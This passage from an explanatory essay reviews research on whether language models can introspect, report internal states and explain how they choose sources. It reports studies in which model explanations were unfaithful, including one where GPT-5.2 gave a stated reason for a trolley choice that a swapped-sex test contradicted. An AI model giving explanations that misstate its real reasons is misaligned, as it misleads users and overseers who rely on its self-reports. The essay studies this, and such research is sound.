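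The fourth condition is much harder to meet. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that a system could use a simple rule to print "my activations were altered" whenever its activations exceeded a certain size. Its reports could be highly reliable even if it didn't represent its own state as altered. Similarly, a model might output the word "context" in response to a signal that the document is relevant, without representing anything about how it answered.

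Models can sometimes appear to introspect without consulting their internal state. An earlier study asked models to predict how strongly they would favour memory or the context when the two conflicted. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on only the model's initial vectors for two names, such as "France" and "Rome". The classifiers predicted this preference at least as well as the models did, perhaps because a name's frequency in training text affects which source a model follows. Guessing from the names can't explain the copying experiment, where the names stayed the same, but it could help a model report its sources accurately in ordinary use.

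A model's success at reporting one internal state is also weak evidence that it can report others. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's activations on one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence had changed. Early in training, a linear probe identified the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance (11.1%). By the end of training, the model was right 89.6% of the time, but only 37.7% when the researchers made the change at a different layer. The probe beat chance even before training began. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model may succeed by reading an easily accessible trace, without any general ability to inspect its own processing. The source trace could be such a trace, since a single direction per layer and span captures most of it.

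Models can also fail to report states that affect them. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes what it calls a pain state, an internal state that changed a model's behaviour and remained readable from its activations. With one small exception, the model reported the state no more often than matched controls did.

### "How do you choose your sources?"

A general question about a model's habits differs from one about the answer it has just given. If a user starts a conversation with "How do you choose your sources?", the cache contains no earlier choice to report. The model could repeat what its training text says about such systems, imagine a case and predict what it would do, or draw on knowledge of its own tendencies stored in its weights.

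There is some evidence for the last possibility. Singh and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Plunkett and others, who trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when classifying options. The models then reported those weights accurately, although they could not have worked them out from general knowledge. But this kind of self-knowledge may develop late. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) found that models learned a new behaviour long before they could describe it accurately.

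Other results are mixed. *Looking Inward* (2024) found that models trained to predict their own behaviour could do so in simple cases but struggled with long outputs, such as stories. Choosing sources for a literature review looks closer to the harder case. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises a test of 21 open models, in which each model's judgements about grammar matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. It also describes classic experiments in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were not the real causes.

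The largest test of whether models' explanations are useful comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make decisions, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Five other models then predicted the first model's decision on a similar case, with and without its explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

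$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If the predictors were right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the gain would be 8/30, or about 27%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanation also helped more than an explanation by another model that had made the same decision, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack. That knowledge may not involve observing the decision, because the same weights produce both the decision and the explanation and could bias both in the same way.

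Between 5% and 15% of explanations misled all five predictors. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it avoided intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. A model could likewise explain that it chooses sources for their relevance and then change its choice when someone swaps the publishers' names.

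In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that a model's explanations reflect its real reasons. They argue that a model generates an explanation by the same process as its answer and has no access to information about that process. The copying experiment is evidence against this argument in general, because the same process can read state left by earlier steps. But the argument is stronger for an open question, where no such state remains and the model can describe its habits only if training has stored something about them.

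None of these researchers asked models how they choose sources. The small models that Song and colleagues trained to favour an invented shop would be well suited to testing this. A researcher could ask them, and copies without that training, which shop they prefer. If only the trained models named the invented shop, they would have some knowledge of their own preference. They might still be unable to describe how they choose, especially if the choice depends on something like matching names.
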